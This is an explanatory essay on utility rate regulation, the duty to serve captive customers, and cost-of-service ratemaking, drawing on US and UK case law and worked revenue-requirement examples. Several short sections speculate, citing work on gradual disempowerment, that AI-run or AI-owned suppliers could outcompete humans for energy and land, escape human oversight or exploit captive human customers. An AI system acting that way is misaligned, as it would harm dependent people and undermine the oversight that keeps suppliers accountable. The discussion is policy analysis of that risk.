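# Utility rate regulation and the essential-facilities doctrine as protection for captive consumers

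## Captive customers, monopoly suppliers and AI-run supply

Utility regulation is the law governments use to control the prices and service of firms that supply electricity, water, gas and similar necessities. Legislators in the United States began to build it in the late nineteenth century and extended it for most of the twentieth. Since the 1970s, they have freed some industries from price control altogether and opened parts of others to competition (Joskow 2005, *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*). The remaining regulation applies mainly to networks of wires and pipes.

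The usual justification for utility rate regulation is that some buyers have no other supplier. Antitrust law protects these buyers less directly. A court applying its essential-facilities doctrine may order the owner of an asset to share it with rivals who need it and cannot practically duplicate it.

### Who is captive

A captive customer is a buyer who needs the good and has no other practical supplier. The Harvard Electricity Policy Group's glossary entry *Captive Customer* covers anyone without "realistic economic alternatives" to the local utility, even where the law lets that person buy from a competitor. For example, a tenant may have the legal right to generate her own electricity but have no roof for solar panels.

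The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2008), which oversees wholesale electricity sales in the United States, defines captive customers differently, as wholesale or retail customers who buy electricity from a franchised utility under cost-based regulation. Because this definition depends on how the government regulates the seller, it excludes a household that buys from an unregulated monopolist, even though that household has no other supplier. The economic definition is the better guide to who needs protection.

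FERC wrote its rules to stop a less obvious way of exploiting captive customers, through a utility's trades with a sister company that sells in the open market. If the utility sells power to the sister company below the market price, or buys from it above the market price, the sister company's shareholders gain and the utility's customers make up the difference through their rates. Between two companies without captive customers, shareholders gain nothing from such pricing because they also bear the loss, and FERC has waived some of its restrictions in such cases. An AI developer that bought a utility would have the same incentive in dealing with its own data centres.

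### Natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The term describes costs and demand, whatever the number of firms that happen to be there. Let C(q) be the cost of producing a quantity q, and suppose that k firms could share the total output Q between them. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of dividing Q. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive.

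A water company that lays its network at a fixed cost F and then pays c for each unit it delivers has an average cost of F/q + c, which falls as its output q rises. A second company would have to lay its own pipes under the same streets, and customers would together pay F twice. Falling average cost is enough to make a natural monopoly, but it is not necessary. In Joskow's example, C = 1 + q², average cost is lowest at q = 1 and rises afterwards, yet one firm remains cheaper than two up to an output of √2, about 1.41, because demand is still too small to justify a second firm's fixed cost.

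A natural monopoly need not hurt anyone if rivals could enter and leave the market without loss, because the threat of entry would hold the price near average cost. Pipes and wires don't meet this condition. A water main can't be dug up and sold in another city, so a newcomer has to spend money it can't recover before it has any customers. Few companies try, because the incumbent can cut its prices as soon as the new pipes are laid.

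Antitrust law also gives captive customers little protection against monopoly prices. Joskow notes that having monopoly power is not itself illegal in the United States. A firm whose monopoly comes from the technology of its business can charge a monopoly price without breaking any antitrust rule, which is why legislators turned to controlling prices directly.

### The monopoly markup

How high would that price go? The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. (Economists usually write it with a minus sign; the formulas here use its size.)

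Suppose the firm raises its price P by 1 percent. It gains 1 percent of P on every unit that it still sells. It loses ε percent of its sales, and on each lost unit it gives up the margin between the price and the marginal cost, MC, which is the cost of producing one more unit. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss cancel, so P = ε × (P − MC). Rearranged, this is the markup formula:

(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

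At an elasticity of 4, the monopolist charges a third more than marginal cost. At 2 it charges twice marginal cost, and at 1.25 it charges five times marginal cost. As the elasticity falls towards 1, the price rises without limit.

When elasticity is below 1, the formula has no solution. An elasticity of 0.5 would require a margin twice as large as the price, which is impossible while costs are positive. In practice, if the firm raises its price by 10 percent, it loses about 5 percent of its sales. Its revenue rises and its costs fall, so it has reason to raise the price again. It stops only when the customer's behaviour changes, either because the household has run out of income, which is the only limit for a buyer with no alternative, or because an outside option (a private well, a generator, a move to another town) has become worth its price.

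Most measurements for power and water fall in this dangerous range. Sikl, Irsova and colleagues (2025) pooled the published estimates in *Price Elasticity of Electricity Revisited* and found average elasticities of 0.231 in the short run and 0.532 in the long run. The figures fell to 0.116 and 0.303 after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others. Researchers at Duke University's Nicholas Institute (2025) also found household demand for electricity in the United States inelastic (below 1) over both periods. For water, *Urban Water Demand* (2026), a study of 580,000 households in metropolitan Western Australia, reports short-run elasticities of 0.09 in winter and 0.27 in summer.

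The one sharply different estimate comes from Jesse Buchsbaum's *Long-Run Price Elasticities and Mechanisms*. He used a lasting difference in the prices that residential customers faced to estimate a long-run elasticity of 2.4, against 0.36 in the short run. If he is right, a monopolist that planned years ahead would raise its price no further than about 1.7 times marginal cost. The pooled evidence points to a lower long-run elasticity, but long-run responses are hard to estimate, and a study designed to catch them deserves some weight. Even a high elasticity would offer little reassurance, because Buchsbaum found that low-income customers respond most in the long run, and an elasticity does not distinguish a family that insulates its house from one that sits in the cold.

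All these studies describe how people behave around the prices they paid, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would do at five times those prices. But where the studies show demand staying inelastic for years, something other than the customer, such as a regulator or a public owner, is probably holding the price down. An unregulated monopolist would never leave its price at that level, since it could earn more by raising it.

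Part of the gap between price and marginal cost covers fixed costs and is not exploitation. If the water company charged only c per unit, it would never recover the F it spent on the network. To break even, it has to charge its average cost, which can be far above marginal cost in a business made mostly of pipes. The monopolist earns excess profit only when its price is above average cost, and much of the difficulty of regulating utilities comes from trying to find out what that average cost is.

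### Power, water and food

The natural monopoly in power and water is the network that delivers them to households. Many countries have let rival generators compete to produce electricity, but one firm in each area still owns the wires, so households can sometimes choose their electricity supplier but not the firm that delivers the power. Competition is even harder in water, because water is heavy and cheap, and moving it by tanker costs far more than piping it.

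Joskow points out that it is hard to call food less essential than electricity, yet nobody has shown any interest in creating regulated monopolies to grow and distribute it. Governments have at times regulated the prices of agricultural commodities, but those industries had many firms, so natural monopoly was never a plausible reason. The United States provides food stamps to people who cannot afford to eat and lets them shop where they like. Joskow sensibly concludes that controlling a monopolist and helping the poor are separate problems that may call for separate policies.

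The difference is that a household can carry home a month's rice from any shop within reach, but not a month's electricity. Bread's supply chain includes farms, grain elevators (silos where farmers deliver grain for storage and sale), railways, ports, mills, bakeries and shops, and most of these stages have several firms to choose from.

Some stages of the food supply chain, however, have few competitors. A district may have one grain elevator within trucking distance, a region may have one deep-water port, and a whole livestock trade may depend on a handful of processors. The captive customer at these stages is often a farmer or trader, and consumers feel the effect later, in the shop. Antitrust law and claims of access to an essential facility therefore suit food better than regulating the price of bread, because they apply at the stage where competition failed.

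### Markup and scarcity

A necessity can become expensive because a monopolist overcharges for it or because it costs more to supply. Suppose households in two towns pay 20 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. In the first town, the full cost of supply is 10 cents, and a monopolist keeps the other 10 cents. In the second, the full cost is 20 cents because other buyers have bid up the price of fuel, land and equipment, and the supplier makes no excess profit.

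The bills are identical, but an order to charge 10 cents would help only in the first town. In the second, the supplier would lose money on every unit. It would stop investing and eventually stop supplying, and officials would have to ration what was left. Joskow describes this as the general result of holding a regulated price below cost, because a private firm will not keep supplying unless it expects to recover what it spends.

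Lawmakers designed utility regulation for the first town. It aims to keep the price near the supplier's cost, so when an honestly reported cost rises, the lawful price rises too. A higher bill often reflects both markup and higher costs, and a supplier earning a markup has an obvious motive to call all of it cost. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suppose in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems could become the rival buyers, competing with people for land and energy. That would be the second town's problem, and it could arise even if every supplier were fair.

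### Three ways for AI to enter

When AI is used to supply power, water or food, it matters who makes the supplier's decisions and who owns the supplier. The answers give three cases that people often confuse.

The mildest case is a human-owned firm that uses AI. Its managers may have a model forecast demand or draft a filing to the regulator, but a person approves the price and answers for it. The law applies to this firm as it did before. The firm may get better at using its monopoly power, since the markup formula depends on elasticity and a good model could estimate elasticity street by street.

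In a fully AI-run supplier, AI systems decide prices, investment and operations, even if every shareholder is human. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards this, because AI systems will eventually make faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains, and companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. The argument is weaker for a water company with no competitors, where the pressure would have to come from investors who want higher returns or regulators who refuse to pay for human managers. Since profits still go to people, fines can still deter them. But it could become much harder to find out why the firm set a particular price.

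The last case is a firm owned by digital minds. A digital mind is an AI system or emulated brain (a computer model that reproduces the workings of a biological brain) that has interests of its own or that the law treats as having them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe machines with conscious experiences and desires, able to reason and decide for themselves, whose interests could matter for their own sake. Nobody knows whether any exist. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious, and that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree.

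The law could let AI systems own property without first settling whether they feel anything. Ownership requires legal personality, the capacity to hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Ordinary companies have it, though nobody supposes that they feel anything. If legislators gave it to AI systems, those systems could hold shares in a waterworks. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

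Digital minds owning or regulating utilities is a supposition about the future. Digital ownership would not change the markup formula, because a profit-maximising monopolist with the same costs charges the same price whoever owns it. It would change who receives the money and what they do with it. A digital shareholder would not need the water, but might be one of the largest buyers of the power.

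### The question and four answers

Could the tools that protect people from human monopolists also protect biological humans from suppliers that AI systems run or own? Would those tools still work if the regulators were digital minds too?

Defenders of regulation argue that a customer who cannot leave needs a right to service at a price that is tied to cost or capped. Where competition is possible, they think the owner of the bottleneck should have to give rivals access to it. On this view, it matters little who or what the supplier is, provided that the regulator can see what it is doing and make it obey.

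Critics who stress regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of their customers, doubt that the tools worked especially well even against firms run by people. They would expect a more capable supplier to capture its regulator more thoroughly.

On the scarcity view, regulation can remove a markup, but markups may be a smaller danger than rising costs. If energy and land come to cost more than people can pay, a price set at cost will still ruin them.

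Captive customers have kept their protections partly because the state needs their votes, work and taxes. A state that no longer needed these might stop enforcing the rules.

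## The case for a duty to serve

An ordinary business can choose its customers and close when it likes. The public-utility tradition makes an exception for a business that controls a necessity people cannot get elsewhere. That business must serve everyone in its territory who asks and pays, on reasonable and equal terms. A captive customer who will go without heat or water if she refuses an offer has not agreed to its terms in any useful sense, so the law sets some of the terms for her.

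### From wharves to grain elevators

English courts imposed a duty to serve long before electricity companies existed. Innkeepers and common carriers (businesses that transport people or goods for anyone who pays) had to accept all comers. Rossi (1998), in *The Common Law "Duty to Serve" and Protection of Consumers*, cites one scholar who traces the innkeeper's duty to worries about crime at inns, so monopoly may not have been the original reason. Rossi finds a closer ancestor of the modern utility in the medieval mill. Villagers needed the mill to make flour for bread, and only the lord of the manor could afford to build it. His court then compelled everyone to grind their grain there, which made them captive customers by law.

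Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century chief justice, gave the argument its classic form in a treatise on ports. The owner of a private wharf could charge whatever he and his customers agreed. If his was the only wharf in the port, his charges had to be reasonable, whether the king had licensed only one or the port was so new that nobody had built another. Hale expected more of a ferry owner, who had to run his ferry at the proper times, keep it in good order and take a reasonable toll, or pay a fine.

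In 1810 an English court applied Hale's rule to the London Dock Company, which owned the only warehouses where importers could store wine before paying tax on it. The company claimed the right to charge any rent it liked. Lord Ellenborough answered that a company taking the benefit of a monopoly had to serve the public on reasonable terms in return.

American judges extended the duty to railways in the nineteenth century. Some of the worst abuses involved favoured shippers such as Standard Oil, which demanded a rate of 10 cents a barrel while others paid 35. By the 1890s courts were also applying the duty to telephone, gas and water companies. In 1901 Indiana's highest court ordered a gas company to connect a new customer even though the company said it was already short of gas.

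Most of these companies held a franchise, a government grant of the right, often exclusive, to run the service. Their duty to serve could therefore look like something they owed in return. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators held no franchise, which made theirs the important case. In 1871 Illinois capped their storage charges at 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn and Scott, who ran one of the elevators, refused to take out the required licence and charged more than the cap, and a court fined them $100. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877.

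Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen grain elevators, and every January they published the rates they had agreed on among themselves. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through their buildings on its way east. The state's attorney general argued that people who had to deal with such an owner were under "a moral duress to submit to his terms". Chief Justice Waite called the arrangement a "virtual" monopoly. He held that anyone who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control as long as that use continues.

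Justice Field dissented. He argued that Hale meant property that the owner had dedicated to the public or held by some special privilege, whereas Munn and Scott had built their elevator with their own money. If public need were enough, he wrote, a legislature could fix the rent of every house, since people need homes far more than they need grain storage. This is a fair objection to Waite's broadest language, which would cover almost any trade, but it is weaker against the facts of the case. A tenant who can choose among thousands of landlords is much less exposed to overcharging than a farmer facing nine firms that have agreed on a price.

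*Munn* helps captive customers most by basing the owner's obligation on their dependence on him. If the obligation had arisen only in exchange for a government favour, a supplier that gained control of a necessity through its own investment would have owed them nothing. An AI-run supplier might well gain such control without seeking a state franchise.

### Two cases about food

The Chicago elevators stored food but did not sell it to the city's residents. In 1920, Kansas tried to bring food producers under public control. Its legislature declared the production of food, clothing and fuel to be affected with a public interest and created an industrial court that could fix wages in those industries to keep production going. The court ordered a small meatpacker, the Charles Wolff Packing Company, to raise wages, though the firm had lost $100,000 the year before and could not pay the new wages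 without losing more.

In *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company. Chief Justice Taft wrote that a legislature could not make a business public merely by declaring it so, and that nobody had thought a butcher's or baker's business was public enough for the state to set its prices. A shopkeeper, he wrote, "may sell or not sell as he likes". Taft accepted that some private businesses, including the elevators in *Munn*, had become public because people could not do without them and the owners could exploit that. He doubted that meatpacking qualified, since nationwide competition set the price of meat.

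Taft added that even if the company did qualify, Kansas could not force it to keep operating. Under *Munn*, owners could escape control by closing the business. A state could require continuous service only if the owner had taken on that obligation when entering the business, as a railway or utility does when it accepts a franchise. This is a serious gap for captive customers, because a price cap is little use if their only supplier may respond by shutting down.

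Eleven years later the U.S. Supreme Court widened the power over prices again. New York's Milk Control Board, created in 1933, had ordered shops to charge 9 cents for a quart of milk. A Rochester grocer named Nebbia was convicted of undercutting that price after he sold two quarts and a 5-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, in effect giving the bread away. The Court upheld his conviction in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). It agreed that the dairy industry was not a public utility and showed no sign of monopoly, but held that neither fact mattered. There was "no closed class or category" of businesses whose prices a state could control. A price-control law was valid unless it was arbitrary, discriminatory or irrelevant to a policy the state was free to adopt.

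The law in *Nebbia* protected farmers, who in 1932 had been receiving much less for their milk than it cost to produce. Legislators also argued that farmers losing money would become careless about contamination, and that the cities' future supply was in danger. That argument has some merit, because shoppers who benefit from cheap milk one year still need dairy farmers the next. But New York had a glut of milk, so the more immediate danger was to farmers' incomes, and shoppers paid to relieve it. The statute let the board set maximum prices as well as minimum ones. *Nebbia* therefore gives consumers of food no right to a fair price. The legislature may raise or lower prices, and as the Court had already said in *Munn*, the remedy for a legislature that abuses this power is to vote it out.

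### The parts of the duty

A modern utility usually accepts its duty to serve as part of a bargain. *The Traditional Utility Monopoly*, a chapter in a legal textbook, says the utility gets the exclusive right to serve a territory and in return must serve every customer there without undue discrimination, meet quality standards and consent to reasonable regulation.

A utility has to extend its network to new customers within its territory, sometimes at a loss. New York's regulator ordered a gas company to supply Douglaston, a growing suburb of about 330 homes a mile and a half beyond the company's last main. The existing mains were nearly full, so the company needed eight miles of new ones, on which it expected a return of only 2.25 percent. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1917, saying that a utility could not "pick and choose" the profitable parts of its territory. Rossi reads the decision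 as tacit approval for cross-subsidy, in which some customers' bills help pay for service to others.

By the time he wrote, all fifty states had broadly accepted a rule that requires utilities to make only reasonable extensions of service. A Kentucky court ordered a water supplier to connect three customers 500 feet from its main without charging them in advance. A New Jersey court approved a $34,570 extension for 36 customers who would bring in about $1,600 a year, because the cost would make no material difference to the utility's finances. But someone who builds an isolated house on a distant hillside will probably have to pay for the line.

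A utility must serve customers in similar positions on equal terms. It cannot sell a better place in the queue or give one large buyer the kind of rebates that railways gave Standard Oil. It can still charge different prices if it can justify the difference, for example because one customer is cheaper to serve.

**Adequate service.** Hale's ferry owner had to keep his boat in order, and a water company likewise has to maintain its pressure. Water companies in England and Wales currently may not fit devices such as trickle valves, which reduce the flow to a home, to make people pay. Without that rule, a company forbidden to disconnect a household could reduce its flow to almost nothing instead.

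**Limits on disconnection.** The Water Industry Act 1999 also ended water companies' power to disconnect homes for unpaid bills, though households still owe the money. According to the government's *Explanatory Notes, Water Industry Act 1999* (1999), the protection extends to caravans and houseboats that are someone's main home, and to schools, hospitals, care homes, prisons and fire stations. Companies can still disconnect most other businesses. Thames Water's *Disconnections and reconnections code of practice* describes how the company does this by shutting the outside stop valve, and identifies the sites it cannot legally disconnect.

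American rules on heating are mostly weaker, because they protect people for a season. In Wisconsin, utilities may not cut off residential heating for non-payment between 1 November and 15 April. WXPR's *Winter moratorium on utility disconnections now in effect in Wisconsin* (2025) reported that they don't have to reconnect anyone who lost service before the ban began until that customer has arranged to pay. A family cut off in October can therefore spend January without heat. Ontario closed this gap last winter by requiring that customers already cut off for non-payment be reconnected by 1 December, according to the Ontario Energy Board's *Winter Disconnection Ban*. According to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, Minnesota protects customers from October to April, but only if they contact the utility and set up a payment plan.

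Some regulators restrict shutoffs by temperature rather than by date. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Weather Restrictions*, Maryland bars a shutoff on any winter day when the forecast for the next 72 hours includes a temperature of 32°F or below. A utility can seek an exception by swearing that the shutoff will not threaten anyone's life or health. Since June 2026, New York utilities have had to stop disconnections for non-payment on days when the heat index reaches 90 degrees, according to Orange and Rockland, one of those utilities.

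Where households can choose among competing electricity or gas retailers, no single retailer is responsible for the whole territory. One may fail, and others may turn away customers with poor credit. Under a supplier-of-last-resort rule, a designated company must serve these customers. In Great Britain, the energy regulator, Ofgem, can direct another supplier to take on the customers of one that has failed. American states with retail competition commonly have a default service for households that have not picked a retailer. AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, wants states to keep this service. In *Retail Electricity and Gas Restructuring*, it says default customers should have the protections that utilities gave before competition, at prices that do not follow the short-term wholesale market.

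Rossi would put the duty to serve on the company that owns the local wires for as long as the wires remain a natural monopoly, and pay for it with a charge on everyone they serve. This is sensible because households can switch retailers but not wires.

### Why food shops have no such duty

In the United States and almost everywhere else, a supermarket has no general duty to sell food to a hungry person who can pay. Discrimination laws forbid it to turn her away for certain reasons, such as race, but do not require it to stock bread, open in her district or stay open there.

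The main reason is competition, on which *Wolff Packing* relied, and it is still a good reason in a town with several grocers. The law also depends more on whether a seller has pipes or a franchise than on how much customers need the service. Missouri's winter shutoff rule covers gas and electricity from investor-owned utilities but excludes propane delivered by truck, as Nodaway News' *Missouri Cold Weather Rule began November 1* explains. It also excludes municipal utilities and cooperatives. A family that heats with propane needs heat as much as one on the gas main, and may have only one dealer willing to deliver.

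History offers some support for a broader duty. Rossi discusses the legal scholar Joseph Singer's argument that the common law once required every business open to the public to serve the public. Rossi allows that Singer may be right, but points out that a utility's obligations go much further, because a utility may have to build a line and run it at a loss.

A legislature that wanted to put food sellers under a comparable duty would have to write most of it from scratch. It could begin by identifying the sellers that people depend on, perhaps any grocer or delivery service with no rival within a set distance. The law would then have to define each seller's territory, require it to sell to anyone there who pays, and set a minimum range of staples, since a seller could otherwise comply while stocking almost nothing. It would also have to require sellers to get permission before closing. After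 *Nebbia*, an American state would have little trouble defending the price rules. Forcing an existing shop to stay open would be harder to justify. The safer method, which *Wolff Packing* left available, is to make continued service a condition of a licence that the seller accepts before it opens.

If a grocer had a duty to serve, somebody would have to pay for its shops that lose money. A utility can spread such losses across its whole territory because rivals cannot take its profitable customers. But competitors without the duty would open next to the grocer's best branches, so the legislature would have to exclude them, tax them or pay the grocer a subsidy. In a district with several shops, this would be expensive and unnecessary. It starts to make sense only if one supplier becomes the sole practical source of food, which could happen more easily with home delivery than with corner shops.

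### Access at a price

The duty to serve gives a customer access at the lawful rate, but she may not be able to pay it. Rossi opens with a ten-month-old baby in Orlando, Florida, whose heart monitor ran on household electricity. In 1997 the power company cut off the family's apartment because his parents had not paid for three months. The company had a duty to serve the family and had done so, presumably at a lawful rate.

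One reply from defenders of the duty is that a shutoff rule gives people time to find the money, which is most of what a family needs after a lost job or a hard winter. The rule does less for a family whose income is permanently too low to cover its bills. In Wisconsin, customers who had not arranged to pay by 15 April 2026 again risked losing service, as Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service had warned.

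The other reply is that regulators can add help with bills. Pennsylvania's utilities put hundreds of millions of dollars a year into discounts, insulation and hardship funds, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Urges Consumers Call Utilities Now to Stay Warm Safe and Connected* (2025). This help works while most customers can pay their own bills and a little of someone else's. If the lawful rate rose beyond what most households could afford, too few would be left to share the cost, and taxpayers would have to provide the money. Rossi himself expects a tax on electricity sales to eventually be the better way to pay for access, because it would make legislators decide openly how much to spend.

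### When the supplier fails

A duty to serve also depends on a supplier able to perform it. A court can order a water company to repair a main, but the order does not give a bankrupt company the money to do so. The best reply within the tradition is that the network outlasts the company, because the mains stay in the ground and another operator can run them. In England and Wales, a court can appoint a special administrator to keep an insolvent water company operating until it is rescued or sold.

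Supplier-of-last-resort rules serve the same purpose for retailers, which own few physical assets and can fail suddenly. They work well when one badly run firm collapses, but much less well when a jump in fuel prices ruins many firms at once, because the replacement supplier has to buy energy at the price that bankrupted the others. Unless the regulator lets it recover that cost, it may fail too.

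Every part of the duty to serve has to be paid for. A legislature that requires a company to connect suburbs, maintain pressure and keep non-payers connected must also decide how much the company may collect, and from whom.

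## The case for rates based on cost

Most American regulators use cost-of-service regulation, setting rates so that a utility's revenue covers its prudent costs plus an allowed return on invested capital. In *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, Joskow and Schmalensee (2024) describe how state commissions apply this method to privately owned companies, which serve almost three-quarters of the country's electricity customers.

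The best argument for setting rates at full cost is that it protects both customers and investors. The company could otherwise overcharge its customers, because they can't leave. But the company can't move its pipes and wires either, so a regulator who wanted to please voters could cut the price until it covered only wages, fuel and repairs. The company would keep operating because it would lose more by closing. Its investors would never get their money back, and nobody who had seen this happen would pay for new mains.

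Costs also leave records, such as invoices, payrolls and bond contracts, which a commission can check and the company's opponents can dispute in public. A commission has no such evidence for what a "fair" price would be apart from cost.

### From costs to a price

The total that a utility may collect in a year is its revenue requirement:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

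The rate base is the depreciated value of the investment on which the utility may earn its allowed return. Depreciation repays investors over the life of the equipment, while the return pays them for the use of their money and the risk of losing it.

A hypothetical electricity company has a rate base of $1,000 million. Half is financed by debt at 5 percent interest and half by shareholders, whom the commission allows a 10 percent return. The company's operating costs are $200 million, half of which is for fuel.

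| Item | Calculation | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $100m fuel, $100m wages, repairs and other costs | 200.0 |
| Depreciation | | 40.0 |
| Interest | 5% × $500m | 25.0 |
| Shareholders' return | 10% × $500m | 50.0 |
| Income tax | 21% of $63.3m | 13.3 |
| Revenue requirement | | 328.3 |

Interest and the shareholders' return together come to 7.5 percent of the rate base. The tax line is larger than 21 percent of $50 million because shareholders receive their return after tax. To leave them $50 million, the company must earn $50 million ÷ 0.79, or $63.3 million, before tax.

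If the company sells 2,500 gigawatt-hours, it needs about 13.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Of this, 8 cents would cover its operating costs, and the other 5.1 cents would go to lenders, shareholders and the tax office. Once the network had been built, a regulator could cut the rate to 8 cents, and the company could still supply electricity for a while.

The return on equity is the most disputed part. A commission can look up the interest rate on the company's existing bonds, but it has to estimate the return shareholders require. Joskow and Schmalensee call the usual methods "surprisingly unsophisticated" compared with modern finance, and economists disagree about whether the estimates are too high. Raising the return by one percentage point would give shareholders another $5 million a year and cost customers about $6.3 million, including tax. A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month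 would pay about $2 more a month.

If the allowed return matches what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, the formula repays them exactly. Suppose a $100 million machine lasts two years and investors need 7.5 percent. In the first year customers pay $50 million of depreciation and a $7.5 million return. In the second, only half the investment is outstanding, so they pay $50 million and $3.75 million. Discounted at 7.5 percent, those payments are worth

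57.5 / 1.075 + 53.75 / 1.075² = $100 million

at the start. Customers could not pay less without investors losing money.

The formula also makes charges for a machine fall as it ages and jump when the company replaces it, even though the machine works equally well throughout. This barely affects a company with thousands of assets of different ages, but a small water company with one treatment works may have to raise bills sharply in a single year.

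### A rate case from filing to appeal

A rate case is the formal proceeding in which a commission uses these figures to set lawful prices. Governors appoint most state commissioners, though voters elect them in ten states. The utility usually starts the case, at a time it chooses, by filing proposed rates with supporting accounts and testimony.

The utility bases its filing on a test year, twelve months of costs and sales used to represent the period ahead. Some commissions use the latest full year, adjusted for known changes, and others use a forecast. The sales figure matters as much as the costs. If the commission in the example expects 2,500 gigawatt-hours and customers buy 2,600, the company collects another $13.1 million and spends only about $4 million more on fuel, so a utility has good reason to forecast low sales.

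In discovery, the commission's staff and the other parties send the utility written questions and demand documents. How well this works depends partly on how many staff the commission has. Joskow and Schmalensee report that commission staffs in fourteen states ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California, and most of these agencies regulate several industries.

The other parties, called intervenors, may include large factories, environmental groups and a public consumer advocate, who often works under the state's attorney general. A household can intervene too, but hiring an expert witness to save $2 a month wouldn't be worth the money. Without a public advocate, the customers with the least choice would often have no one to represent them.

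At the hearing, witnesses submit written testimony, rebut one another and answer cross-examination, although many cases now proceed entirely on paper. The parties increasingly settle some or all of the issues and ask the commission to approve the settlement. This saves money, but only those who could afford to take part negotiate the deal.

The commission then issues an order that sets the revenue requirement and the rates and explains its reasons. A party that objects can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. The utility may argue that the rates are too low to recover its prudent costs, and intervenors may argue that they are too high. The new rates stay in force until the next case, apart from automatic adjustments for costs such as fuel.

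The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944) describes one such case in detail. Hope produced and bought gas in West Virginia and sold most of it to five companies that distributed it in Ohio and Pennsylvania. In 1938, Cleveland and Akron complained that Hope's prices were excessive. Hope wanted a return of at least 8 percent on a rate base of $66 million, which it calculated by estimating the cost of rebuilding its system.

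The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, rejected that estimate as conjecture. It started from the $52 million Hope had spent on the property, subtracted $22.3 million for depreciation and for gas already extracted, and added about $4 million, mainly for working capital and future investment. That left a rate base of $33.7 million. The commission refused to include about $17 million more, largely the cost of drilling wells. Hope had already charged most of that to customers as an operating expense, and including it would have let the company collect the money twice.

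The commission allowed Hope a return of 6.5 percent, or $2.19 million a year, noting that good gas-company bonds were yielding close to 3 percent and that Hope had secure markets and little risk. Hope had been earning at least $5.8 million, so the commission ordered it to cut its annual charges by at least $3.6 million.

### Which costs count

A commission can use two tests to decide whether a utility may recover money it has spent. The prudence test is whether a reasonable manager would have made the decision with the information available at the time. The used-and-useful test is whether the asset is now serving customers. A power station can pass the first test and fail the second if the company had good reasons to start building it but later had to abandon it.

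Suppose $100 million of the example company's rate base is money it spent on a plant that it then cancelled. If the commission applies only the prudence test and finds the decision reasonable, the plant stays in the rate base. Customers pay about $8.8 million in the first year for the return and tax, plus depreciation, and get no electricity from it. Under a strict used-and-useful test, they pay nothing for the plant. Pennsylvania has at times taken a middle course, letting the utility recover the money over several years, perhaps $10 million a year for ten years, without earning a return on the unrecovered balance.

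The used-and-useful test seems fairer to captive customers, who had no say in the project. In a competitive market, a manufacturer cannot bill its customers for a factory it never finished. But investors who bear the risk of failed plants will want a higher return on everything else, so customers may still pay for those plants indirectly. The prudence test keeps that return lower but depends more on how well the commission judges the company's decisions.

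Commissions sometimes disallow very large sums. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, Georgia's regulator refused in 2023 to let the utility charge customers for $3.3 billion of the cost of two nuclear units at the Vogtle plant. They add that most disallowances are small. The totals alone do not show whether this is because most utilities spend sensibly or because commissions miss much of the waste.

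### Dividing the bill

After setting the total, the commission divides it among households, businesses and industry. *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, describes the method. Analysts first sort costs by function, such as generation, distribution or billing. They then classify each cost by whether it depends on energy use, demand at busy times or the number of customers, and allocate it to the customer classes that cause it.

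The classification can shift a great deal of money between groups of customers. Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on wires, and households use 40 percent of the energy but account for half of demand at the busiest hour. Households pay $24 million if the commission treats the wires as an energy cost and $30 million if it treats them as a peak-demand cost. The company collects the same total either way, so it has less reason than its customers to care which classification the commission chooses.

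Since customers share the same wires, no calculation can find the one true cost of serving a household. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Electric Cost Allocation for a New Era*, Wisconsin's commission has routinely considered several cost studies, along with the effect on bills, without relying on any one of them. Some regulators limit sudden changes, for example by giving no customer class more than twice the percentage increase of any other. Households may gain from this discretion, and commissions sometimes have business customers subsidise them, but households can also lose if a large employer argues more effectively for a discount. Operators of very large loads, such as data centres, often want rates of their own.

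### The constitutional floor for investors

A legislature that controls a commission could order it to set rates so low that a utility's owners lose their investment. American courts treat such rates as a taking of property without just compensation. The courts have found it harder to decide how much compensation is enough.

In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a case about railway rates, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Court explained that this rule imitated a competitive market, because a good investment could earn more than a normal return on its cost and a useless one would earn nothing. But the value of a utility's property depends on the rates it can charge, and the commission was trying to set those rates. Utilities seldom sold their plants, so there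 was no market price either. The parties argued instead about what it would cost to rebuild the plants.

Valuing a utility by what it had invested could give a very different result from valuing it by what it would cost to rebuild, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bluefield Water Works & Improvement Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923). West Virginia's commission valued a city's water company at $460,000, relying heavily on what the company had invested. The company's engineer estimated that rebuilding the system at 1920 prices would cost $1.19 million, after depreciation. The Court held that the commission had been wrong to disregard the rise in prices since the war, and that a 6 percent return was too low. It said a utility was entitled to a return similar to that of other businesses in the region with similar risks, but not to the profits of a speculative venture.

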